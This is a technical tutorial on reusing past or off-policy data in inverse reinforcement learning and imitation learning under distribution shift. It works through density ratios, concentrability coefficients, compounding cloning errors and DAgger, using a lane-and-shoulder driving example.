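# Reusing past data in inverse reinforcement learning when the data distribution has shifted

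## Background: learning a reward from demonstrations, and data from other policies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem for optimal behaviour. They suggested using it to acquire a skill from an expert or to work out what reward a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task that an expert can demonstrate, but for which it is hard to specify how to trade off the various aims.

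Someone who wants to learn a reward often already has data from policies other than the current one, such as last year's driving logs or trajectories from earlier versions of the policy in training. Whether they can reuse this data depends on which part of the calculation they need it for.

### States, policies and occupancy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$. In the finite-horizon version an episode lasts $H$ steps, and $H$ is the horizon. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H$; the sum of the rewards along it is the return, and the policy's expected return is

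$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\Big].$$

In IRL everything here may be available except $r$, although in many applications $P$ is unknown too.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The policy therefore enters the product once per step. A small difference in how a car steers changes where it is ten seconds later, even though the road and the physics stay the same, so data from one policy can misrepresent another.

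The occupancy $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. With it, the expected return becomes a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_h(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

A policy affects its return only through its occupancy, so two policies with equal occupancies earn equal returns under every reward. Averaging $d^{\pi}_h$ over the $H$ steps gives the share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Some papers use a discounted version for episodes without a fixed end. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) weights each later step by a further factor $\gamma < 1$ and rescales so that the shares add up to one.

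### Cloning the expert, or inferring what the expert wants

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action in each demonstrated state. It needs no reward and no interaction with the environment, but it learns only from states the expert visited. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace its compounding errors to the difference between those states and the states the learner reaches by itself. Interactive methods, including IRL, let the learner experience the consequences of its own actions and so learn to recover from its mistakes. A reward is also more likely than a policy to remain useful when the environment changes. For example, a policy cloned from driving on dry roads may be useless on ice, whereas a reward for arriving promptly without a collision would still apply.

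The price is that behaviour does not determine a reward. For an expert policy $\pi_E$, the feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert is optimal:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi_E) = \{\, r : J(\pi_E, r) \ge J(\pi, r) \text{ for every policy } \pi \,\}.$$

The zero reward is always in this set, because every policy then has a return of zero and the expert ties for best. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that finding a single feasible reward is trivial and aim to recover the whole set. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs, which excludes zero and fixes the scale, but a constant reward is still feasible. In a driving task, a reward that is the same at every step, even in a collision, is as consistent with careful driving as one that penalises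 collisions. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed the heuristic of preferring the reward that best separates the observed policy from other, worse ones.

Two details of the definition matter for old data. First, Zhao and colleagues, following common practice in IRL, require the expert to be optimal from every state and every step, including states the expert never reaches and so never demonstrates, while the formula above requires optimality only from the starting distribution. Second, both versions assume the expert is exactly optimal. Kim and colleagues argue that this often fails in practice, since robot operators differ in proficiency and human raters of language models are imperfect. They relax the condition to allow each demonstrator's return to fall short of the optimum by a declared amount $\epsilon$.

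Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by choosing a probability model. They describe a path $\zeta$ by its feature counts $f_\zeta$ (miles of interstate, number of left turns) and score it by $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's average feature counts, and they pick the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. When actions have deterministic effects, this gives $P(\zeta \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)$, so paths of equal reward are equally likely and paths of higher reward are exponentially more likely. The gradient for fitting $\theta$ by maximum likelihood is then the expert's feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles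 of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the rest. On the test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, against 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. Good route prediction is some evidence for the model, but it does not show that the weights are the drivers' own, because Ziebart and colleagues used the entropy principle to choose among the many weights that would fit.

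### The adversarial form

Ziebart and colleagues could compute the learner's half of that gradient directly, because they had a map of the road network and hence knew $P$. Without such a model, an algorithm has to estimate it by running the learner. Adversarial imitation learning makes this explicit. It treats IRL as a game over the gap between expert and learner,

$$L(\pi, r) = J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r), \qquad \min_{\pi} \max_{r} L(\pi, r),$$

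where $r$ ranges over a bounded class of rewards (without a bound, multiplying the reward by a constant could enlarge the gap for ever). Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, describe the standard loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Reward step: change $r$ so that $L$ rises.
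3. Policy step: change $\pi$ so that $J(\pi, r)$ rises under the new reward, which lowers $L$.

Because return is linear in occupancy, the gradient of $L$ with respect to the reward at state-action pair $(s,a)$ and step $h$ is $d^{\pi_E}_h(s,a) - d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$. The reward goes up where the expert spends more time than the learner and down where the expert spends less. If no reward in the class gives the expert a higher return than the learner, the learner performs at least as well as the expert under the true reward, provided the class contains it.

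The game does not remove the ambiguity. Ren and colleagues stress that the expert only has to outscore the current learner under a reward that the reward step proposes, and need not be optimal under it. Such a reward may therefore lie outside the feasible set. Once the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, $L$ is zero for every reward, so matching the expert does not show that the last reward in the sequence is the right one. The guarantee applies to the policy, so anyone who plans to keep the reward and optimise it again, perhaps in another environment, needs a separate argument.

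### Two data sets that age differently

The two terms of $L$ draw on different data. Demonstrations supply the expert's term $J(\pi_E, r)$. The learner's term $J(\pi, r)$ needs transitions from the learner itself, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, point out that matching rewards in this way demands rollouts of the current policy. Suppose now that both data sets are old. The demonstrations come from $\pi_E^{\text{old}}$ and the learner's transitions from $\pi^{\text{old}}$. The reward step then works with

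$$\hat{L}(\pi, r) = L(\pi, r) + \big[J(\pi_E^{\text{old}}, r) - J(\pi_E, r)\big] + \big[J(\pi, r) - J(\pi^{\text{old}}, r)\big].$$

The bracket for the expert is zero if the expert behaves as they did when the demonstrations were recorded, in the same environment and from the same starting states, so age alone does not make demonstrations less useful. If the expert, the task or the environment has changed, collecting fresh learner data does not remove the bracket, and the game settles on a policy that imitates the expert's past behavior.

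Zhao and colleagues take an in-between case as their offline setting. The recorded states come from a behaviour policy (whatever policy generated the stored data), and the expert supplies the action in each state. Although every action is right, averaging a reward over this data does not give $J(\pi_E, r)$, because the expert would have visited the states in different proportions.

The bracket for the learner behaves differently, because the learner changes at every iteration by design. If the algorithm reuses the last $N$ policies' trajectories, Chen and colleagues show that the reward step maximises

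$$J(\pi_E, r) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(\pi^{k-n}, r)$$

in place of the gap for the current policy $\pi^{k-1}$. The reward keeps falling in states that the learner has already stopped visiting, and it falls too little in states that the learner has only begun to visit. This error is small when successive policies are close to one another, and new rollouts remove it at a cost in interaction.

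In the policy step, Chen and colleagues also use transitions, but to estimate $P(s' \mid s,a)$ by counting how often each next state followed each state-action pair. Old trajectories are valid for this count as long as the environment is the same, because the probability of the next state does not depend on which policy chose the action. They provide no data on pairs that no past policy tried, and they can still be misleading evidence about the learner's current return.

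### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes Sutton and Barto's definition, in which on-policy methods evaluate or improve the policy that makes the decisions, and off-policy methods evaluate or improve a different policy from the one that generated the data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists earlier trials in a replay buffer (a store of past transitions), parallel workers and human demonstrators as possible sources of off-policy data. An off-policy learner usually keeps adding to its buffer, whereas in offline learning the data set is fixed. As Levine and colleagues describe offline learning, a behaviour policy that may be unknown collects the data once, and the learner does not interact with the environment until training is over.

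Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, avoids the older term "batch" reinforcement learning because some writers use it for offline learning and others for learning in rounds that still gather new data. In IRL, a single algorithm can also fall under several headings. Its demonstrations are typically a fixed set, its reward step may require fresh rollouts, and its policy step may train on everything in the buffer. A claim that a method "works off-policy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which step reuses the old data. If the policy step does, the algorithm must score each stored transition again with the current reward, because the reward changes from one iteration to the next.

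### What a safety guarantee covers

In this literature a reward or policy is safe to use when theory bounds the regret, the return lost under the true reward relative to the expert or to the best policy. A result by Ren and colleagues shows the usual form. After $T$ rounds of the game, the mixture $\bar{\pi}$ of all the policies so far satisfies

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar{\pi}, r) \le \frac{\text{Reg}_{\pi}(T)}{T} + H\,\frac{\text{Reg}_{f}(T)}{T}.$$

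Here $\text{Reg}_{\pi}(T)$ bounds the total gap by which the learner trailed the expert under the rewards chosen during the game. $\text{Reg}_{f}(T)$ measures how much less those rewards separated expert and learner than the best single reward in hindsight. The true reward belongs to the class, so the gap under it is at most the gap under the worst reward in the class. Because the reward step has small regret, that worst-case gap is only slightly larger than the gap under the rewards it chose. The gap under those rewards is small because the learner did nearly as well as the expert on them. Stale data invalidate the bound on the worst-case gap, because the reward step then has small regret for $\hat{L}$ and not for $L$.

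Guarantees can also apply to the reward itself. Zhao and colleagues prove that planning with an estimated reward loses little performance if the estimate is nearly correct along some near-optimal policy and never exceeds the true reward. The second condition matters because planning favors behavior whose reward is overestimated.

Both kinds of bound concern only expected return, which leaves out much of what people mean by safety. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 100 steps, a policy with a regret of 1 could match the expert in 99 episodes out of 100 and earn nothing in the other. If the expert drives dangerously, a learner with zero regret relative to the expert may do so too. The result of Ren and colleagues assumes that the true reward is in the reward class, which nobody can check from demonstrations alone, and it applies only to the policy at the end of training. Training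 itself may involve interaction that, as they note, can be unsafe in the real world.

### A driving example with two regions

In a simple driving example, a car is either in its lane or on the shoulder at each step. In the stored data, the car is in the lane for 98% of steps and on the shoulder for 2%. Under the current policy, it is in the lane for 80% of steps and on the shoulder for 20%. These figures are occupancies, averaged over the steps of an episode and summed over actions.

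The stored data could have come from human drivers who seldom leave the lane. If drivers on the shoulder still steer back as they did then, the data and the current policy differ by a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of states has changed but the expert's choice in each state is the same. The data then contain a few correct examples of what to do on the shoulder. If the road authority has since opened the shoulder to rush-hour traffic, drivers may now stay on it, and the old examples show the wrong action. This is a conditional shift, which can't be corrected by changing the proportions of lane and shoulder data.

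The data could instead have come from an earlier, steadier version of the learner and stand in for the current policy in the learner's term of $L$. If the expert, like that earlier version, spends about 2% of the time on the shoulder, the expert and the learner would look almost the same there. The reward step would then hardly lower the shoulder's reward, even though the car under the current policy spends a fifth of its time there.

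## Measuring the shift: which distribution moved, and by how much

One can often estimate the size of a covariate shift, and that size limits how far an error can grow. A conditional shift may leave the distribution of states unchanged.

### Four cases and how to tell them apart

| Stored data | What the calculation needs | Question that identifies the case | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own trajectories | Correct rewards or actions in the learner's states | Will the learner reach states that the expert seldom reaches? | Covariate |
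| An earlier learner's trajectories | The current learner's return | Has the policy changed since it generated the data? | Covariate |
| Expert actions in states that another policy reached | The expert's return | Did someone other than the expert determine which states appear, and how often? | Covariate |
| Demonstrations from before a change of expert, task or environment | The expert's present choices | Would the expert act differently today in a recorded state? | Conditional |

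An expert's trajectories remain the right data for estimating the expert's return $J(\pi_E, r)$. Problems arise when the learner relies on them in states the expert rarely visited, such as far out on the shoulder of the road in a driving task.

With an earlier learner's trajectories, only the distribution of state-action pairs has shifted. The rule for choosing actions has changed, but this isn't a conditional shift, because the input here is the state-action pair and the reward for a pair is the same whoever chose the action.

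The third row is the offline setting of Zhao and colleagues. In this setting, for example, a test driver might weave deliberately while an expert states at each moment what they would have done. Zhao and colleagues also allow weaker feedback, in which the expert only marks whether they might have taken the recorded action.

The last row includes cases where behavior changes without a change of mind. A careful driver brakes earlier on ice because the same action now has different consequences. This change in consequences also makes the old counts of next states wrong, so it affects the policy step as well as the demonstrations. A data set can fall under several rows at once, for example if last year's test driver drove unsteadily and the traffic rules have changed since.

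Research on supervised learning also distinguishes covariate shift from conditional shift, which it calls concept shift. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, points out that covariate shift can hurt a classifier unless the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible prediction for every input. Similarly, changing the mix of state-action pairs would do no harm if the reward were exactly right at every pair, but a fitted reward has errors, and the new mix may put more weight on them. Conditional shift is generally harder to adapt to, because the relation between input and output has changed in an unknown way.

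New states alone don't show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose recent traffic footage shows that cars now spend more time on the shoulder, but not how their drivers steer once there. Drivers may be drifting onto the shoulder more often and still steering back, or they may have decided to stay there. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) has a comparable result for classification: under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate covariate shift from prior probability shift, in which the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. To find out whether the expert has changed, someone has to observe or ask the expert again in states like the recorded ones. It makes sense to do this first, because the measures below all compare distributions of states and actions, and none of them detects a change in what the expert would do.

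### Total variation and the density ratio

Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the share of the stored data at a state-action pair and $d(s,a)$ for its share under the target distribution, such as the current policy's occupancy. The total variation distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d,\mu) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a} |d(s,a) - \mu(s,a)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of state-action pairs. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the driving example, the stored data is 98% lane and 2% shoulder, and the current policy's data is 80% lane and 20% shoulder, so the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18$.

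If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean reward per step under the two distributions differs by at most their total variation distance, which is 0.18 here. Over an episode of 100 steps, the return estimated from old trajectories therefore differs from the current learner's return by at most 18. The error is exactly 18 if the reward is 1 on the shoulder and 0 in the lane, because the old data give a return of 2 and the true return is 20.

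Total variation does not reveal how thinly the data cover the places where the target has moved. If the stored data were split evenly between lane and shoulder and the current policy had a 68:32 split, the distance would again be 0.18, although both regions would have plenty of examples. The density ratio makes the difference visible:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The ratio $w$ never exceeds 1.36 in the even-split example. In the original example, it is $0.80/0.98 \approx 0.82$ in the lane and $0.20/0.02 = 10$ on the shoulder, so each recorded step on the shoulder has to count ten times. The average of $w$ over the stored data is always 1; in the original example, it is $0.98 \times 0.82 + 0.02 \times 10 \approx 1$.

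Unlike total variation, the ratio depends on which policy supplied the data and which is the target. If the data came from the unsteady car and the target were the steady one, the ratios would be about 1.2 in the lane and 0.1 on the shoulder. Data from a policy that wanders can cover a steadier policy, but data from the steadier policy often doesn't cover the one that wanders.

### Concentrability: one number for coverage

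A concentrability coefficient turns the ratios into a single figure. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the largest ratio that a given policy $\pi$ produces at any state-action pair. This is the single-policy coefficient:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\, \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

This is the worst-case form, in which one badly covered pair determines the value. The coefficient is at least 1, because two distributions that each sum to one cannot have a ratio below 1 everywhere. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the data as expert data when the target is an optimal policy and the coefficient is close to 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that imitating the behaviour in the data may then be enough.

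The all-policy coefficient, the maximum of $C^{\pi}$ over all policies, is small only if the data cover everything that any policy could reach. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses the game of Go to show how demanding this is, because almost every position and move is reachable under some policy. Collecting data uniformly would keep the coefficient finite, but both the coefficient and the amount of data required would grow with the number of states.

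How much the data must cover depends on whether the target policy is known. If the goal is to evaluate the current learner or the expert, the data need to cover only that policy. If someone plans to optimise the learned reward later, the resulting policy can't be known in advance, because it depends on the reward and any errors in it. All-policy coverage would solve this problem. Pessimism, which lowers estimates where data are thin, can work with less coverage.

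There are also averaged forms, which a single rare pair affects less. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) replaces the maximum with a root mean square over the stored data:

$$C^{\pi}_{2} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[w(s,a)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses a form of this kind for a single target policy. According to the paper, earlier offline work had used this form either with all-policy coverage or, in the single-policy case, with algorithms that required too much computation to run. Zhao and colleagues instead average the ratios by adding them up over all steps and state-action pairs and dividing by the number of steps times the number of states, so every state counts equally, however rarely it appears in the stored data.

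For the driving example, the versions are as follows if we treat each region as one state with one action and the shares as equal at every step.

| Coefficient | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy, worst-case | larger of 0.82 and 10 | 10 |
| Single-policy, root mean square | $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.82^2 + 0.02 \times 10^2}$ | 1.6 |
| Single-policy, average of Zhao and colleagues | $(0.82 + 10)/2$ | 5.4 |
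| All-policy, worst-case | $1/0.02$, for a car always on the shoulder | 50 |

A reported coefficient of 5 can therefore mean quite different things, so comparing two theorems requires checking how each defines the coefficient. Some papers take ratios of averaged occupancies, as here, while others take a separate ratio at each step, which gives a maximum at least as large. In every version, the coefficient is infinite if the target visits a pair that has probability zero in the stored data.

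### How an error on old data carries over

Let $e(s,a) \ge 0$ be the size of the error at a state-action pair, for instance $|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)|$ for an estimated reward $\hat r$. If every density ratio is at most $C$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[e] = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,e(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,e(s,a) \le C \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,e(s,a) = C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e].$$

The average error under the new distribution is at most $C$ times the average error under the old one. This is the basic transfer inequality, and the same idea underlies theorems that give a sufficient number of demonstrations in terms of concentrability.

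In the driving example, suppose the estimated reward is off by 0.01 on average over the stored data, and all of the error is on the shoulder. The shoulder makes up 2% of those data, so the error there must be $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. The current policy spends 20% of its steps on the shoulder, so the average error over its steps is $0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. This is exactly ten times the average error on the stored data, so the bound's constant cannot be lowered without more information about where the error lies. Over 100 steps, the return under the estimated reward could be wrong by 10, compared with 1 on the stored data.

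If the same old average error of 0.01 were spread evenly over the lane, with none on the shoulder, the current policy's average error would be about 0.008, slightly better than before. The old average is the same in both cases, so reporting it alone hides the difference that matters here. It is better to report errors by region and show thinly covered regions separately.

The root-mean-square coefficient has its own inequality, which follows from Cauchy–Schwarz:

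$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[e] \le C_2 \,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]\big)^{1/2}.$$

On the shoulder example this gives $1.63 \times 0.071 \approx 0.115$, a little above the true 0.10. The coefficient is smaller, but it multiplies the root mean squared error, which is larger than the mean error when the mistakes are concentrated. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that the mean squared ratio never exceeds the maximum ratio. Hence $C_2 \le \sqrt{C}$, so any bound on the maximum ratio also gives a bound on $C_2$.

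Using the inequality in IRL raises two issues. The first is that it requires a value for $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e]$. For a cloned policy, $e$ can be disagreement with the expert, which can be measured on held-out demonstrations. For a reward, the error can't be measured because nobody observes $r$. Any guarantee that the average error is small must therefore come from a theorem about the method that fitted the reward, and it depends on that theorem's assumptions.

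The other condition is that $e$ stays the same function when the distribution changes, which is false under a conditional shift. Take $e$ as disagreement with the expert's old choices, and let $\Delta(s,a)$ be 1 where the old and new choices differ and 0 elsewhere. The disagreement with the expert's present choices is at most $e + \Delta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[e_{\text{new}}] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e] + \mathbb{E}_{d}[\Delta].$$

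If drivers used to steer back from the shoulder and now stay on it, the last term is 0.20 for the current policy. This term remains even when $C = 1$.

### How small policy differences add up

So far the shares of lane and shoulder have been given. Often one knows instead how far two policies differ in each state, for example when an algorithm has saved the action probabilities of an earlier learner. Lemma 4.2 of Chen and colleagues converts these differences into a bound on the occupancies. Take two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the same environment, with the same starting states. Let $\delta_i$ be the total variation between their action probabilities at step $i$, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits at that step. Let the gap $G_h$ be the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the absolute differences between their occupancies at step $h$, which is twice the total variation of the occupancies.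 Then

$$G_h \le 2\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_h).$$

The lemma extends a result of Achiam and colleagues (2017) for discounted problems to episodes of fixed length.

The proof bounds the gap between the two state distributions one time step at a time. The gap from the previous step carries over, and the shared transition probabilities cannot enlarge it. The policies can also choose different actions in the same state, which adds at most twice their total variation, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. Both policies begin with the same state distribution, so the total gap is at most the sum of these additions.

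If the policies differ by 0.001 at every step, the gap at step 100 is at most $2 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.2$. If they differ by 0.01, the bound is 2, which is the gap between two distributions that do not overlap at all, so the bound excludes no possible gap.

How loose the lemma's bound is depends on whether the environment and the policies allow recovery. Suppose an old policy never leaves the lane, while a new one moves to the shoulder with probability 0.001 at each step and stays there. The gap at step 100 is then 0.19, close to the bound of 0.2. If the probability is 0.01, the gap is 1.27, which is below the maximum but still large for two policies that agree 99% of the time in the lane.

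Suppose both cars leave the lane with probability 0.01 per step and differ only in how they return. The older car steers back with probability 0.5 per step and the current one with probability 0.04. In the long run they spend about 2% and 20% of their time on the shoulder, as in the running example. Their policies are identical in the lane, and the total variation distance between them on the shoulder is 0.46. The average distance over the states the older car visits is about 0.009 per step, so the bound at step 100 is about 1.8. The actual gap is about 0.36. The bound is larger mostly because each return to the lane removes part of the earlier divergence, which the lemma does not account for.

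However, the lemma is practical because either policy can play the part of $\pi$, including the older one. Someone with the stored trajectories and both policies' action probabilities can average the differences between those probabilities over the stored states, without any new driving. If the resulting bound is small, the old trajectories are close to what the current learner would produce. A large bound is inconclusive, and finding the actual gap then requires rollouts of the current policy or a model of the environment.

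The density ratio can be large even when the gap between the distributions is small. In the example where the old car never leaves its lane, the two distributions differ by only 0.19 at step 100, but the ratio on the shoulder is infinite. The ratio of occupancies is also different from the ratio for whole trajectories, which is the product of the action ratios at all steps and can be exponentially large in the horizon, as Jiang and Xie show.

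### What data can establish about the ratio

Where the stored data and the target overlap, one can estimate the density ratio from samples of both. With a few discrete regions, counting is enough. If 200 of 10,000 stored steps and 100 of 500 fresh steps are on the shoulder, the estimated ratio is $0.20/0.02 = 10$, with a standard error of about 1.1 assuming the steps are independent. Successive steps of one drive are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, and treating whole trajectories as the units is a safer way to compute it.

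When states are images or long vectors of sensor readings, a classifier trained to distinguish stored from fresh state-action pairs, using equal numbers of each, can replace the counts. If it gives probability $p$ that a pair is fresh, the estimated ratio is $p/(1-p)$. On the shoulder, a perfectly calibrated classifier would output $0.20/(0.20+0.02) \approx 0.91$, which again gives a ratio of 10. Large ratios matter most, but their estimates are the least reliable because there are few stored examples and $p$ is near 1, where a small error in $p$ changes the ratio greatly.

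Both methods can miss a shift within a category. The ratio of 10 is an average over the whole shoulder. If the cars in the stored data all kept to the shoulder's inner edge and the current policy drives along the outer edge, the ratio at the outer edge is infinite. Merging states can't raise the maximum ratio or the total variation but can lower them, so a low estimate is weaker evidence of a small shift than a high estimate is of a large one.

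Estimating a density ratio also requires samples from the target distribution. When the target is the current learner's distribution, these samples come from fresh rollouts. When the demonstrations were collected in another policy's states, they come from some complete trajectories by the expert. No samples are available for a policy that does not exist yet. The coverage coefficient in offline theory depends on the unknown optimal policy, so it cannot be computed exactly from the data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating proxies for coverage, such as density ratios, and withholding deployment when they indicate poor coverage.

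### What has to be assumed about unvisited states

A region can be missing from the sample even if the old policy sometimes visits it. If the policy spends 0.1% of its time there, the region has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent steps. Someone looking at the data can't tell this region from one the policy never visits, and in both cases the expert's choice there is unknown.

More data from the same source will not help if the region really has probability zero. Chen and Xia (2026) prove a general version of this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A conditional distribution, such as the expert's choice given the state, is determined only on the source distribution's support (roughly, the region the source can produce). Outside the support it is arbitrary. Its average under a target that extends outside the support is therefore arbitrary too, and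 the usual measure of conditional shift has no definite value. Without seeing the expert on the shoulder, nobody can work out how much the expert's behaviour there has changed.

Chen and Xia pair source inputs with mostly nearby target inputs and measure how much the outputs differ across each pair. They choose the pairs using optimal transport, which finds how to move one distribution onto another over the least total distance. The resulting measure is well defined even when the source and target inputs don't overlap, and it can be estimated from labelled data from both distributions. Their error bound assumes that the fitted function and the loss change at a limited rate as their inputs change.

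For driving, the pairing would match an unrecorded state on the shoulder with a recorded one at the edge of the lane. That is reasonable if the shoulder is the same asphalt as the lane. It is unreliable if there is a ditch, because a few centimetres can then separate a harmless state from a crash, and a reward that varies slowly with position would be nearly the same for both. The old data contain no steps on the shoulder, so deciding which case applies requires knowledge of the road.

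Without any such assumption, one can still limit the damage if the target seldom goes there. Suppose the target spends a share $m$ of its steps at pairs that the data do not cover, the ratio is at most $C$ elsewhere, and no error exceeds 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[e] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e] + m.$$

Rashidinejad and colleagues have a related term for states in which the best action never appears in the data, and they attribute it to missing mass. With $m = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the unvisited region adds at most 1 to the error in the return. But $m$ depends on the target policy, and a policy that seeks out overestimated rewards may have a far larger $m$ than the policy it was measured for.

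## What covariate shift does to imitation without a learned reward

Behavioural cloning is the easiest way to use old demonstrations, so it makes sense to check whether it is good enough before learning a reward. This section assumes that the expert, the task and the environment have not changed since the data were recorded, so the remaining danger is covariate shift.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

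*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a clone's mistakes compound, giving a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon. To derive the bound, assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the expert is deterministic. Let $\epsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert at step $h$, in the states the expert visits at that step, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_h$ over the $H$ steps. Held-out demonstrations give an estimate of $\epsilon$.

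Now start the expert and the clone in the same state and let all chance events turn out the same way for both.

1. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so the first disagreement comes at step $h$ with probability at most $\epsilon_h$.
2. After it, the clone may earn nothing for the rest of the episode. It loses at most $H-h+1$.
3. Adding up over the steps gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \epsilon_h\,(H-h+1) \le H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\epsilon_h = H^2\epsilon.$$

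One factor of $H$ is there because the clone has $H$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can reduce the total return by up to $H$.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step in the lane gives a reward of 1, and the clone chooses a different action from the expert in 0.1% of the states the expert visits. The bound on the regret is then $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. A clone that drives off the road with probability 0.001 per step and never gets back loses 4.9 on average. Over 1,000 steps, the same clone loses about 368, which is 75 times as much in an episode ten times as long. If each mistake lost only one step's reward, the average loss would be 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000.

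The bound is tight. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, adapted from Ross and Bagnell, with three states and a reward of 1 for each action that matches the expert's. With the numbers above, the clone takes the wrong first action 10% of the time and reaches a state that the expert never visits. The expert could return from it in one step, but this ability doesn't help the clone because the demonstrations contain no recoveries, and the clone repeats the wrong action until the episode ends. Its average error on the expert's states is $0.1/100 = 0.001$ and its regret is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, which equals the bound.

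### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the missing labels:

1. Record the expert's own trajectories and train a first clone on them.
2. Let the current clone drive, and record the states it reaches.
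3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next clone on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the clone that does best on validation data.

The expert may also take over from the clone for a random fraction of the steps, since early clones make many mistakes and visit states that later ones won't. The average of that fraction over the rounds has to approach zero. According to Ross and colleagues, the version in which the expert takes over only in the first round often performs best in practice.

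DAgger reuses old data. The states in its dataset come mostly from earlier clones, so their distribution is out of date, but every label is still correct because the expert chose it.

To see when this helps, let $\epsilon_{\pi}$ be the clone's rate of disagreement with the expert in the states the clone itself visits. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action in such a state can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare a series of mixed drivers, in which the clone drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Going from $t-1$ to $t$ changes one action, which the clone chooses in a state from its own distribution, and the expert drives afterwards in both cases. The change costs at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at step $t$. Summing over $t$ gives

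$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le u\,H\,\epsilon_{\pi}.$$

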